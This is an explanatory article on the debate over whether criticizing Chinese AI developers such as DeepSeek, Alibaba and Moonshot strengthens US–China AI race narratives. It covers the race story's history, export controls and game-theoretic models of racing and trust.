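# Whether criticizing Chinese AI developers feeds US–China race narratives

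## What is the disagreement about?

Companies in China now build AI models that come close to the best American ones, and many publish them for anyone to download. Some safety researchers object to how these companies test and release their models, but they disagree about whether to say so in public. One side fears that even accurate criticism strengthens the belief that the United States must beat China to advanced AI, and that this belief makes any agreement to slow down harder to reach. The other side wants to hold Chinese companies to the same standard as American ones. In this debate, "safety researchers" are people in research, policy and advocacy whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it.

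### The Chinese developers and the complaints about them

The Chinese AI company best known outside China is DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 did so well at such low cost that it shocked investors, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in US stock market history. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes GLM. The large technology companies Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance also have their own models.

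Most of these are open-weight models. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model produces in response to an input. A developer that publishes them lets anyone with the hardware run the model privately and alter it. The leading American companies mostly sell access to their strongest models without publishing the weights. Open releases earn researchers at the Chinese companies standing among AI developers worldwide, and rivals' success with open models has pushed other companies to follow. Baidu, whose chief executive had long praised closed models, changed course in June 2025. The Chinese government has also supported open releases. US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, have contributed to a chip shortage that pushes developers towards models that need less computing power. Such models are cheaper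 to run, which appeals to users everywhere.

As a result, Chinese models are widely used. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new adapted models on the site were built on Chinese models. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that nobody knows the full extent of use, because people can run an open model on their own machines without telling anyone.

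Safety researchers criticize developers in any country for how they handle models that might do serious damage. They often fault companies for releasing a powerful model without a safety report (also called a system card), where a developer publishes its risk tests and safeguards, or for using safeguards that simple tricks can bypass. Some object to anyone building systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

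Open weights raise a further problem. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix faults or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can train the safeguards away. The fear is partly about weapons. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, expects future models to be able to guide even groups with modest resources through making and spreading a dangerous pathogen. That concern applies equally to American open-weight models.

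### The race narrative

The race narrative is the story that the United States and China are in a contest for decisive AI superiority, which one must win and the other lose. In its strong form, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects the reasoning from its proponents' writings and calls it the "dominance doctrine". Proponents expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that progress compounds and even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader would then use that lead to build weapons and defenses, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or a missile shield good enough to make nuclear deterrence ineffective. This would give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could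 disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and stay on top indefinitely.

If someone accepts every step in this argument, they could believe that a lead of a few months could determine the world's future, and that a few months of safety testing could lose that lead. The argument also depends on the easily missed assumption that whoever builds such a system will be able to control it, which many safety researchers reject.

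In a milder version, AI is an important industry, and the country that sells the most chips, software and standards comes out ahead. David Sacks, then the Trump White House's AI czar, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." The two versions rest on very different beliefs about the technology, but their supporters can end up asking for some of the same things.

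Most histories start in 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a "New Generation AI Development Plan" that aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defense circles took notice at once. The most detailed account of what followed is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper by critics of the narrative. It adopts their interpretation, but most of the episodes it relies on happened in public. One exception was also in 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI privately warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

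Other companies found the story useful for winning contracts. The defense software company Palantir and the data company Scale AI both pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts in this period. The timing does not prove that the warnings led to the larger request or the contracts, and Transformer acknowledges that some of the people giving the warnings believed them.

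The other commercial use of the race narrative is to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The clearest case is from 2024, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a state bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI." The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. A year later lobbyists made the same argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress considered but did not pass. In its March 2025 advice on the government's AI plans, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one on using copyrighted material for training. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying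 belief that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight.

Both recent administrations adopted the race narrative. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the country was unprepared for Chinese competition, and recommended tighter export controls and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips, which some people in AI safety had worked towards. After ChatGPT appeared the following month, several senior officials came to think that AGI might be close, and that keeping China from reaching it first mattered more than almost anything else. In late 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing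 to and acquiring" AGI.

President Trump kept the race narrative but changed the policy. On his first day back in office he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required basic safety reporting from AI companies. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and Sacks cited it as proof that the president had been right to revoke the order. Six months later the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). Alignment is the match between an AI system's aims and those of the people it serves. Democrats also talk about the race. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

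People agree much less about what winning requires. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that the United States must deny China advanced chips to stay ahead. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and Sacks preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. People have therefore used the race narrative to argue both for and against export controls. Those who invoke it agree more about domestic rules, and mostly want fewer of them.

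### The story of a race and an actual race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), an early paper on the subject, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. An actual race tempts developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and it may raise the risk of conflict. The narrative can do damage even if nobody is racing, because a legislator who believes in a race may vote down a safety rule for fear of falling behind. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also asked what researchers should do about these risks and how else they might describe the development of AI. The present argument about criticism starts from those questions.

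The two sets of risks are connected because the story of a race can help bring one about. An essay from CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argued that the perception of a race endangers each country more than falling behind does, because it could lead everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems. Arbel and Tokson describe the mechanism as a security dilemma, the international relations term for when one state takes a step to protect itself, another sees the step as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe.

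The research group AI Impacts distinguishes between people racing and people having an incentive to race. Two companies may both be racing even though neither would gain much from finishing first. In that case, their racing alone does not justify the danger they impose on everyone else or show that coordination is hopeless.

### Is there a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge and co-author of the 2018 paper, has made the best-known case that there is no race between the two countries. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote at some length, he argues that the narrative "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction." He reasons that one country cannot race alone and that almost everyone promoting the strong version of the story is in the West. He and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, write in The Wire China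 that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close. On their account, the government wants AI adopted across the economy. They do see a race to AGI among American companies.

Chinese policy documents mostly fit this reading. The AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, though the five-year plan of March 2026 has a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

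The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Their companies have had far less money for it than US companies. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese state is also active. Amadori and colleagues note that the government announced 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics, and they cite reports that Chinese AI leaders were warned not to travel to the United States.

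Chinese AI companies have less money than their American rivals but are not far behind. By December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers and vote. Labs can game such rankings, but broader measures also showed Chinese models catching up. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says the model can compete with the latest ones from the leading American companies. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the Chinese labs as doggedly pursuing the American models, with a gap that sometimes narrows and sometimes widens.

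Whether the race narrative is accurate depends on who is supposed to be racing. Chinese companies plainly compete with American ones on capability, and several of them want to build AGI. The strong version of the narrative depends on a Chinese state program to reach AGI first and use it to dominate the world. The evidence for such a program is thin, though public documents are a poor guide to what a government intends in private. Much of the skeptical case also comes from a small circle. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the 2025 paper, co-wrote the article with Loke, and co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's history.

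More recently, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), written after the announcement of Kimi K3. They find it "far from clear" that the two countries are racing and see no public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that the United States has consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They worry that China may start to race if it concludes that the United States already is.

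Arbel and Tokson reach a skeptical answer that does not depend on Chinese intentions. They argue that AI has no finish line because knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The best reply is that self-improving AI might make a short lead permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect chips, industrial capacity and electricity to limit the pace, but that is a forecast, and believers in the strong version will predict something different.

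Even skeptics tend to grant that the countries are rivals. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says the competition and the risks are real but disputes that the race has a single decisive finish.

### Four kinds of statement

Someone who says Chinese AI is dangerous may be making any of several claims, and the debate about criticizing Chinese developers often goes wrong because people don't distinguish between them.

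- A claim about one company's conduct. Anthropic, for instance, has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers of Anthropic's. A complaint that a named company released a named model without a safety report belongs here too.
- A claim about a country's companies as a group, for example that Chinese labs do not take safety seriously. One company's lapse is weak evidence for this. It takes a comparison across many companies, including American ones.
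- A claim about the government. American policymakers hear, for example, that Beijing has little intention of regulating AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke dispute this, and point to China's work on an AI law and a proposed system for overseeing AI security.
- A request for a policy, such as tighter export controls or fewer rules for American developers. Someone can accept every criticism of a Chinese company and still think the policy would make matters worse.

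In its 2025 advice to the US government, which asked for domestic policies, OpenAI warned of "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", with CCP standing for the Chinese Communist Party. The phrase shows how easily criticism of companies merges with criticism of the state, because it attributes the products of many separate companies to the ruling party. Chinese companies do have links to the state, since their models censor sensitive political topics to satisfy regulators. But a company's failure to publish its risk tests may have nothing to do with the party, and American companies can also fail to publish theirs.

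The distinction also affects how far the existing literature applies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer, and Arbel and Tokson mostly examine what executives, lobbyists and officials say about a contest between nations. They criticize claims about China as a whole and the policies based on those claims. Using their arguments against a safety researcher who faults one company's testing would extend them beyond that subject and require separate justification.

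### The two positions

Some safety researchers think that publicly criticizing Chinese developers currently does more harm than good. They expect people who want a harder line on China to use the criticism, whatever the critic intended, as further proof that America must win the AI race. They think this works against both cooperation between the two countries and proposals to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, either in one country or by agreement among several.

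Others hold that safety researchers should criticize Chinese developers as openly as they criticize American ones. They say that staying silent about a Chinese company is a double standard and leaves the subject to people whose main interest is national security. Many of them accept that carelessly worded criticism can feed the race narrative, but they reject silence as the remedy.

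## How could criticism of one company strengthen a story about two countries?

Suppose a safety researcher reports that a Chinese lab released a powerful model without a safety report. This finding about one company can bring a race between the US and China closer only if it changes what people believe about China or what they do about it. People who worry about such criticism think this could happen in several ways. Readers may take one company's fault as China's. People who want a harder line on China may cite the researcher to make their case more credible. The two countries may trust each other less or become more hostile. Most writing on these mechanisms is about talk of a race or about rival developers in general, not criticism of one lab.

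### When a company becomes "China"

The most detailed example of the wording problem comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that covered the chip trade in its *AI Safety Newsletter #19* in August 2023. The center originally wrote that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access" and listed smuggling, buying chips just under the legal performance limit, and investing in the domestic chip industry. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, emailed the center to object, then published the email with commentary as *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?* (2023).

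Sourbut asked who this "China" was. Only the investment was plausibly the government's work. Smugglers and companies did the rest. Nvidia, an American company, designed a chip just below the limit so that it could keep selling to China, and Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent ordered $5 billion worth of it. In both the smuggling and the chip sales, Americans and Chinese were doing business with each other, which made a sentence about national rivalry especially misleading.

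Sourbut tried several readings to see whether any of them made the sentence true:

- "China" could mean the government, as it usually does when a country is the subject of a verb. The sentence is then false, because the government did not do all these things.
- It could mean that the government let companies buy chips because it expects to seize the results later. Sourbut thought this a big stretch of the language, and the claim would need its own evidence.
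- It could mean the Chinese economy as a whole. But an economy does not make plans, and "people and organisations in China" would be more accurate.
- The writer could be reporting how others see the Chinese government. In that case the text should say so.
- It could mean that the government did these things and blamed American provocation each time. That would be clear, but it was not true here.

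The newsletter also said that the US and China had been competing for these chips for years. Sourbut replied that the competitors are companies, and that Google and Microsoft care far more about each other's supply than about Alibaba's. Both objections came from a fear that such language encourages an us-versus-them mindset, which makes people reason poorly and overlook outcomes that would benefit both sides.

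The Center for AI Safety agreed that its use of "China" was ambiguous. It rewrote the passage to name Nvidia and mention smuggling without attributing it to the state, and it cut the sentence about the two countries competing. A copy on the forum LessWrong, *AISN #19*, still has the original wording, so some readers won't see the correction.

Stephen Clare agreed with Sourbut that people adopt an us-versus-them framing too quickly, but rejected the claim that nations were not meaningful players in AI. Clare pointed out that the US government had restricted chip exports, that public subsidies for Chinese chip companies might reach $150 billion, and that every government decides what rules its own companies must follow. Ben Millwood tried to explain the instinct to group companies by country, without endorsing it. Millwood said that American companies share courts, a language and a culture,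 and that the Chinese government seems more willing to take control of private resources. Another commenter expected competition to eventually push both governments into the same strategies, and thought that denying the race would mislead people. Sourbut replied that nobody can be so sure of the future, and that precise wording takes little effort, while talking as if a race were certain could do a lot of harm if it is avoidable.

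Clare also pointed out that people who read about a change in American government policy usually know that agencies and parties argued over it. They know less about arguments inside China, so "China did this" makes a decision sound more coordinated than it was. Something similar probably happens with companies. An American who hears that one American lab skipped a safety report can think of other labs that published one. If the lab is Chinese, it may be the only Chinese lab that person has heard of, and its conduct may seem typical.

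The effect on readers is the doubtful step in this argument. Sourbut showed that a careful organization can publish a misleading sentence, but not that it made any reader more hostile to China. The newsletter was also covering chip purchases, and its writers chose the word "China" themselves. A critic who names the company and the model avoids that mistake, so the harm depends on someone else, such as a headline writer or a senator, making it. Mentioning the government isn't always a mistake either, because regulators share the responsibility if they could require a safety test and choose not to.

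### Borrowed credibility

A politician who wants a tougher China policy has an obvious motive for calling Chinese AI dangerous, so listeners can discount the claim. The same claim is better evidence when it comes from a researcher who wants the US and China to race less, because the researcher doesn't have that motive.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a listener thinks a certain Chinese model has a 50% chance of being unsafe. A hawk would call it unsafe 90% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it were not. Hearing the hawk should raise the listener's estimate only to 53%. An independent tester would report a problem 80% of the time if the model were unsafe, and 10% of the time if it were safe. That report should raise the estimate to 89%. A hawk who can cite the tester therefore has stronger evidence to offer. "Uptake" here means the use of a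 safety finding by people who argue for a harder line.

Criticism of a Chinese lab could strengthen the race story more if it comes from safety researchers whom Washington suspects of being soft on China, because it would be hard to dismiss as bias. In 2023 the policy analyst Bill Drexel wrote in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that safety researchers' praise for Chinese AI rules looked to many in Washington like "playing directly into the hands of the CCP." But Drexel was writing about praise for regulation, and his remark might equally mean that hawks care little about what these researchers think on any subject.

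It is also unclear whether hawks need such criticism to make their case. Transformer's history shows that technology companies argued for a race with China without waiting for evidence from safety researchers. When Trump took office in 2025, for example, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told him in a public message that "America Must Win the AI War."

A tester's credibility also extends only to what the tester found. A failed safety test is good evidence that a model is unsafe, but getting from there to a claim about the Chinese government or a case for weaker American rules takes further argument, which listeners can reject. Someone could use the same result to argue for mandatory testing in both countries. Whether people's use of such criticism to support a race narrative has changed opinion or policy is an empirical question.

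### Lower trust

Some researchers think the choice between racing and holding back resembles an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and otherwise prefers to race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and apply it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argue that a race to build it would risk war and loss of control over the AI, and that even the winner might lose its own democracy, because a few people would control an overwhelming power. Each government would therefore prefer that nobody build it, but would rather race than let the other build it alone.

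A hypothetical example shows the role of trust. The numbers are the value of each outcome to the United States, and China's values are the mirror image.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **US races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability American leaders assign to China choosing restraint. On average, restraint is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above 2/3.

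| Belief that China will restrain | Value of restraint | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.8 | 2.7 | Restraint |
| 0.60 | 2.4 | 2.6 | Racing |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Racing |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 2.1 | Racing |

If the belief falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the better choice flips from restraint to racing, but if it falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the better choice stays the same. The harm therefore depends on how much trust leaders had to begin with. Leaders who already accept the strong race narrative expect China to race whatever America does, so one more bad report about a Chinese lab will not change their decision, though it could make trust take longer to build.

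Katzke and Futerman point out that the threshold, the confidence each side needs in the other, falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with mutual racing. If mutual restraint is worth 10 in the example instead of 4, the threshold drops from 2/3 to 2/9. People who think a race would be catastrophic can therefore accept more doubt about the other side. This complicates the case against criticism, because a report that a model is dangerous may lower trust in the lab that made it but also convince officials that racing is a bad idea.

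In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this version in order to argue against it. Mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 0. If *p* is the probability that China restrains, racing beats restraint by 2 − *p*, which is 1 point even if China is certain to restrain. Criticism that lowers American trust in China therefore does not change the decision. Only a change in the payoffs would, such as a penalty for breaking an agreement.

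Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would gain lasting dominance, so they lower the value of racing alone to 3, the same as mutual restraint. With this tie, even the slightest doubt that China will show restraint still makes racing the better choice. Trust matters only if mutual restraint is strictly better than racing alone, as Katzke and Futerman believe it is.

Published testing can also raise trust. Suppose American leaders put the chance of Chinese restraint at 0.65, just under the threshold in the example, and a test of Chinese models is equally likely to raise their belief to 0.75 or lower it to 0.55. They would race without the test, so it creates an even chance that restraint becomes their better choice. If they start at 0.70, a test that could move their belief by 0.10 either way could instead lead them to race. A fair test must be able to move belief in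 both directions, because anyone who knew beforehand that the result would lower their trust should already have lowered it. The risk of losing restraint is greater when critics publish only the failures and readers do not account for this selection.

Testing could eventually help countries check an agreement. Katzke and Futerman note that the checks would not have to be perfect, because each side's confidence only has to pass a threshold. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists verifying claims about AI systems among the open technical problems that countries would have to solve to show each other that their systems comply. Inspections tend to reveal military secrets, which is one reason arms control agreements are rare. Open-weight models avoid some of that difficulty because outsiders can test them without entering anyone's data center. But testing a released model doesn't show what its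 developer is training next.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They based their choices partly on what the opponent had done before, as the trust mechanism predicts. They also chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind, which has little to do with trust. Governments reading about a foreign company's safety tests may behave differently from participants reacting to an opponent's moves in a game.

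The trust mechanism requires a larger inference from a company's conduct to a belief about China. In the example, *p* is the chance that China would hold back if the United States did. A lab that skips a safety report today is not breaking any agreement between the two countries. Its conduct is little evidence of whether Beijing would restrain it under one, and it takes a further inference to conclude that China would never honor a pause.

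### When the other side is listening

Chinese officials also have to judge whether the United States would show restraint, and they can read what Americans publish. A security dilemma could therefore arise from talk. American researchers might criticize a Chinese lab because they worry about safety, and American politicians might then cite them in a speech about winning the race. Chinese officials might conclude that the United States intends to race, and respond by speeding up China's work, which American politicians would take as proof that they were right. In the numerical example above, both countries could start with a belief of 0.70 and be ready to show restraint, but still end up racing and get 2 each instead of 4, which neither wanted.

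Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Words may therefore matter more in an AI race than in older arms races.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe how one party's trust can lead the other to trust it in return, and how a loss of trust can lead to more distrust. They therefore warn against "unnecessarily adversarial rhetoric." But they also want people to have accurate beliefs about AI development, and recommend correcting those who are misinformed. An accurate report on a lab's testing does not obviously fall under their warning.

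A safety researcher's report could start this spiral only if Chinese officials treated it as a sign of what the US government intends. Export controls, presidential speeches and official strategies give them much better evidence of that. Katzke and Futerman consider even a government's public promise to cooperate a weak commitment when its survival is at stake. If they are right, a nonprofit's complaint should also be weak evidence of US intentions, unless American officials adopt it.

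### Hostility and the willingness to take risks

The mechanisms so far involve beliefs about what China is like or will do. Criticism might also make people care more about beating China. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how such feelings could affect safety.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

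A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team trims its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, the chance that the AI works times how much the team minds a rival's success. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if it wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost balance, at

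*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Below that ceiling, doubling the enmity halves the safety level. More teams also mean less safety, while a higher μ means more, because skill then counts for more than risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the chance of disaster when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams and a μ of 0.5, their formulas give the following results, which are not forecasts.

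| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model and adds a formula for each team's expected gain. When all capabilities are known, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises that gain from about 0.08 to 0.25, because the AI is safer and losing is less harmful.

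Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when teams don't know how capable anyone is. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so a narrow lead means few precautions. This result is about knowing how capable rivals are, not how careful they are, so it isn't an argument against publishing that a lab skipped its risk tests. The distinction is less clear when a safety test measures dangerous abilities. If a test finds that a Chinese model is good at cyberattacks, American developers also learn that a rival is close.

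Other models give the opposite result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The results probably differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. Firms that interact repeatedly have a reason to go slowly if each can see that the other is doing the same.

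Criticism fits the enmity mechanism only if it makes people hate the thought of Chinese success. A finding of carelessness instead suggests that a Chinese AI might fail and cause a disaster. That can also create pressure to race, but Armstrong and colleagues did not examine this effect because the teams in their model are equally hostile and follow the same rule for choosing safety. Suppose an American team has a safety level of 0.8, believes its Chinese rival's is 0.4, and feels no enmity. It expects a payoff of 0.8 if it wins and 0.4 if it loses. It would face the same payoffs if both teams had a safety level of 0.8 and its enmity were 0.5.

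People who say the more careful side must win the race make this argument, and even an accurate, polite report can lead to it. That makes it harder for critics to avoid than the wording problem. The argument assumes that American developers are more careful, a belief that criticizing only Chinese labs would encourage. It also defeats its own purpose if the careful side cuts its precautions to win.

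*Racing to the Precipice* treats enmity as fixed and the same for every team, so it cannot show that criticism raises enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, but they do not examine what raises it. Their model also has no governments, regulators or customers, and nobody punishes a team for being careless.

That last omission matters particularly for criticism. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) presents a race in which outsiders may discover that a developer has ignored safety. If they do, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. If skipping precautions would otherwise raise a developer's earnings by half, doing so lowers its expected earnings once the chance of exposure exceeds one in three. Public criticism could deter carelessness in this way, although the threat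 is weaker for a lab that gives its models away to people who may never read a safety test.

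## Is there evidence that it hardens American opinion or policy?

To show that criticism of a Chinese lab hardened American policy, someone would have to identify a decision that officials would not have made without a particular finding about the lab. That kind of influence is hard to show for any policy. The nearest precedent is the chip export controls of October 2022. Some people who were worried about AI risk helped bring those about, but they did it by asking for controls rather than by criticizing any lab's safety.

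### The October 2022 export controls

Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers at the White House.

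CSET got some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks and backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also funded the research institute RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies during the Biden presidency. Now called Coefficient Giving, the foundation is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses the connection.

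Several people from this circle had publicly argued for controls well before the rule appeared. Carrick Flynn of CSET recommended tighter rules on chip exports in February 2020. That September, Matheny asked Congress for controls on chip-making equipment, coordinated with other countries. Saif Khan, another CSET researcher, told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips, and also recommended looking for ways to work with China to avoid a race to the bottom. He took a technology post at the National Security Council the next month.

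Their arguments were about American leadership, security and human rights. The officials who wrote the rule likewise cited China's use of supercomputers to design weapons. Neither group appears to have raised the question of whether Chinese companies tested their models carefully.

In 2023 the American socialist magazine Jacobin published an article by Jacob Davis that blamed this circle for raising US–China tensions. Davis described the people behind the controls as longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists see AI as the greatest threat to that future. Another Jacobin writer had already called the controls the likely first shot in a new economic cold war.

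Davis documented the testimony and the job titles well, but gave less evidence about what happened inside the government. Davis inferred that Matheny's White House post would have included advising on the controls, and otherwise claimed that the longtermists at least approved of the policy enthusiastically, which doesn't show that they caused it.

The article started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, the online forum of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and overlaps heavily with AI safety. Much of the argument was about who counts as a longtermist. One commenter objected that Eric Schmidt, whom Davis had included, had never expressed longtermist views and treated AI rather like the nuclear bomb, as a dangerous technology that America should build before its rivals. Another replied that the movement could not escape responsibility by disowning everyone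 who did harm in the name of AI risk. A third thought the charge was much stronger against Matheny than against Schmidt.

A more useful exchange followed the congressional commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. Some participants defended CSET, which they remembered as an opponent of escalation whose early research showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed. CSET's *Mainframes*, an analysis of the language people use about AI, gives this defense some support. It asks whether headlines about an AI arms race reflect what elites think, and warns that such framing affects international cooperation. It also calls American leadership in strategic areas of AI an important goal.

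Critics in the same exchange answered that export controls were a central example of a hard line on China, and that supporters of the controls had mainly justified them as a way to beat China in AI. A defender replied that some supporters had liked the controls because they set China back without speeding up American work. That distinction matters to anyone who wants to slow AI development. But the Chinese government probably sees a policy meant to set China back as hostile, whatever its effect on the pace of American work.

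Participants also disagreed about who had influenced whom. One suspected that safety researchers adopted hard positions on China after moving to Washington, where people can lose standing for seeming friendly to Beijing. If so, Washington's hawkishness influenced the researchers at least as much as they influenced policy. Another participant searched the commission's witness list for people close to the movement and found only two testimonies from CSET. On a quick reading, neither clearly supported or opposed an arms race.

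A widely read blog post on AI safety called China the biggest obstacle to regulating AI, then conceded a few lines later that a deal with China might still be easier than learning to control advanced AI. One commenter suggested that a politician could easily remember the first point and miss the second, but nobody showed that any commissioner had read the post.

All of this is weak evidence about the effects of criticizing companies. Flynn, Matheny and Khan asked for controls, while a researcher who complains that Moonshot released a model without a safety report is not asking for them. Nobody in this dispute produced an example of officials turning such a complaint into a chip rule. Still, some officials listened to people who worry about AI risk, and some of those people became officials, which is evidence against the idea that Washington ignores them.

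### Government tests of Chinese models

Officials' use of safety tests is a better place to look for evidence. Many of the tests on Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. CAISI also evaluates models under agreements with leading developers, sometimes before release, and NIST counts more than 40 such evaluations. Its other duties include assessing the state of international competition in AI. In July 2025, the Trump administration's "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" told CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced models from China. The administration had therefore already declared a race when it ordered the tests.

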